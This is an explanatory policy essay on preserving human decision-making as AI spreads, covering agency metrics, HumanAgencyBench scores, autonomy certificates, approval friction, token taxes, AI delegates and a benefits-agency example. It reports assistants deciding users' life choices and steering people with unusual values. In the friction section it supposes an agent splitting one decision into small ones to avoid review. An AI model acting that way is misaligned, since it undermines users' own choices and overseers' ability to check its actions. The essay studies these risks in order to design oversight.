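By the end of the interview, Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. This concession matters because people can agree to a handover only while they can still refuse it. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 event where Sutton had also set limits, suggesting that some AI systems be treated as citizens but excluding self-driving vehicles. Aguirre could accept more independent AI one day if humanity as a whole deliberately chose it. Their hopes are very different, but both positions imply that people should keep the decision about whether to hand over control.

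### Measuring what people still decide

People can lose control of a decision reserved for them without noticing, so some proposals start with measurement. Kulveit and colleagues suggest recording AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, tracking how much popular culture people still make, and using the complexity of new laws as a rough guide to whether citizens can understand them. These measures could reveal a slow decline in human control that no single decision would show. But laws were complicated long before AI, nobody knows what level of any of these measures would be safe, and a government could publish them every year without acting on them.

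*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measures how AI assistants treat the people who use them. The researchers had a language model write messages from imaginary users, selected 500 for each of six behaviours, and gave them to 25 models. Another model then scored each answer out of ten, deducting points for faults on a fixed list.

| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
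|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Holds an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with ordinary benefits such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Sends a paragraph that contains one false claim | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for help without being told the answer | 33.5% |
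| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

When assistants were asked to make a life decision, they typically hesitated and then recommended something anyway. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% on this behaviour, while xAI's averaged 17.8%. Newer models weren't always better. Several of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, but its Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

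These tests address the control people lose when they let a chatbot decide for them. The scoring model agreed moderately well with the average of 468 human raters, and better than individual raters agreed with the average of the others. But each test is a single exchange with an imaginary user, and developers have since replaced the models. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as a target. A company could easily raise one score by making its assistant ask a question before every answer, even when it doesn't need to. A high score isn't always good for the user either, since someone thinking of leaving a job may want a frank opinion and still make up her own mind.

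### Requiring people to take part

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum number of people in groups that make important decisions, particularly in democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. In the five-seat committee where AI holds two seats, one person's vote is enough to pass a motion that both AI members support. A rule that at least two people must support every motion would stop one person and the AI members from outvoting the other two people. The rule wouldn't help if the people hadn't read the motion, or if an AI system had already removed the options they would have preferred.

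They also recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. This addresses the gradual loss of skills and knowledge that makes delegation hard to reverse. An organisation could, for example, run a department without AI for a week and record how many decisions its staff completed and how many they got wrong. Managers might pass the test by choosing a quiet week or easy cases, so an outside inspector should choose both. Even a well-run test of one week wouldn't show whether the staff could cope for a year.

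### Certificates and deliberate delays

A buyer often can't tell how much an agent will decide without asking. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would give an outside body a working agent, along with evidence that it behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The body would run its own tests and issue the certificate or ask for changes. The certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and working environment. A developer that gave the agent access to a new database, for example, would have to apply for renewal.

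Certificates would make it harder for a product update to turn a consultant into an approver without the customer noticing. But developers change their products often, so renewals could become very expensive or very superficial. Companies might also issue certificates for profit, which would give them a reason to please the developers who pay them. And a certificate describes how the agent behaves, not how carefully the user responds. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money carries similar risks to one that needs no approval.

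Mitchell and colleagues want people to have reliable ways to override AI agents. An override is little use to someone who approves everything out of habit, so designers could add friction by slowing the person down at a few chosen steps. For example, the chair firm's software might prompt the owner to write down which product she would choose before it shows her the agent's recommendation.

This would take little of her time if she used it rarely. If the agent sends her 200 requests a week, spending ten minutes on each of the four important ones would take 40 minutes, while spending ten minutes on every request would take more than 33 hours. Friction is probably better placed on plans than on individual commands, because Anthropic's records show that users reject plans much more often. But people can get used to friction too and type the same explanation every time. An agent with aims of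 its own might also divide one large decision into twenty small ones, none important enough to trigger the delay.

### Taxes, ownership and AI delegates

Other proposals are meant to give people influence through money. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that many AI companies bill for. At a rate of 10%, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it charged for tokens. Governments would collect the tax where customers use the AI, so countries without large AI companies would receive revenue too. Cloud providers would check the number of tokens. If they couldn't, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed, auditors would inspect the system from the inside.

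The token tax would help governments replace revenue lost when wages fall. It would do much less to protect jobs, because Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers. The chair firm could replace its invoice clerk with an agent and pay no tax. Customers might avoid the tax by running models on their own computers. The tax could give people some political leverage, because a state that taxes consumers needs them to have money to spend, but they would have little leverage if the state itself paid them that money.

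Wider ownership of AI companies would give people an income that doesn't depend on their jobs. Keep The Future Human suggests that governments could put some of the tax they collect from these companies into a fund that owns shares in them and pays dividends to the public. But dividends don't give the public a say, and if a minister controls the fund's shareholder votes, the fund adds to the minister's influence. Giving each citizen voting shares would spread influence more widely, but only until poorer people sold theirs.

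AI delegates would address a different loss, that of people who lack the time or knowledge to deal with companies and governments that use AI. Keep The Future Human proposes assistants with a legal duty to put the user's interests above those of the company that provides them. Public bodies, non-profit organisations or certified companies would make them available to everyone. This could fail if some people had better delegates than others, as the bargaining experiment at Anthropic showed. A delegate might also act as if its user were more conventional than they are. In the tests by Sturgeon and colleagues, Anthropic's models supported users best overall but averaged only 25.1%, the lowest of any developer, when a user had an unusual value. A farmer who cared more about keeping her land than about its price would need to know that her delegate wasn't steering her towards a sale.

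### A benefits agency

An imaginary public agency that pays disability benefits shows how several of these proposals could work together. It receives 1,000 claims a week, and an AI system reads each file and proposes granting 700 and refusing 300. Wrongly granting a claim costs public money, but wrongly refusing one can leave someone unable to pay the rent, so the agency lets the system grant claims but not refuse them.

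| Decision | Who decides | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies, and how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to prevent wrongful payments | Parliament and ministers | Estimates of both kinds of error, and options from claimants' groups as well as from AI |
| Granting a claim that clearly meets the rules | AI system | Random checks by officials |
| Refusing, reducing or stopping a benefit | An official | The whole file, the claimant's own account, 40 minutes, and authority to disagree |
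| An appeal | An independent tribunal | The evidence and the official's reasons, with the AI's advice kept back until the members have formed a view |
| Changing the AI system or the cases it sends to officials | A named senior official | Results on past cases, and a working earlier version to return to |

The official should read the file and write down a provisional decision before she sees the AI's advice. But if the agency sends her only proposed refusals, she will know the advice as soon as a file arrives. The agency therefore adds 100 randomly chosen claims that the system would grant, without marking which they are, for a total of 400 files a week. At 40 minutes each, they take about 267 hours, or the work of eleven officials who each have 25 hours a week for files. With only three officials, each file would get about eleven minutes.

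To find out whether the officials are really deciding, the agency can borrow the method Anthropic used on its testers and add fictitious files in which the system wrongly recommends refusal. It should use invented claimants so that no real person loses money. These illustrative figures show what a manager might look for:

| Measurement | Officials are deciding | Approval has become a formality |
|---|---|---|
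| Wrong refusals caught among 20 fictitious files | 18 | 5 |
| Typical time spent on a file | 35 minutes | 3 minutes |
| How often officials keep their own view after the AI disagrees | About half the time | Almost never |
| Refusals that a tribunal would overturn in a random sample | 3% | 15% |

Twenty fictitious files are enough to detect a serious problem. If officials who read carefully catch 90% of such errors, they have less than a one in 100,000 chance of catching ten or fewer out of twenty. The tribunal should review a random sample as well as appeals, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal and others may be too ill to try.

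The agency also has to know whether it could manage without the system. Handling all 1,000 weekly claims by hand would take 27 officials, and the agency has 11. They could decide about 410 claims a week, so the number of people waiting would grow by nearly 600 each week. To keep the decision to use the system reversible, the agency would need to be able to call on 16 other trained people, perhaps from elsewhere in government, and give them enough real files each year to stay in practice.

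The agency could most easily undermine all this by changing which cases reach an official. Suppose it renames some refusals "incomplete applications" and lets the system close them automatically. The officials would still catch 18 of the 20 fictitious files and spend 35 minutes on each real one, but fewer of the people who lost their benefits would have had their cases decided by a person. The agency should therefore publish how many claims end without payment, whatever it calls them, and how many of those an official decided.
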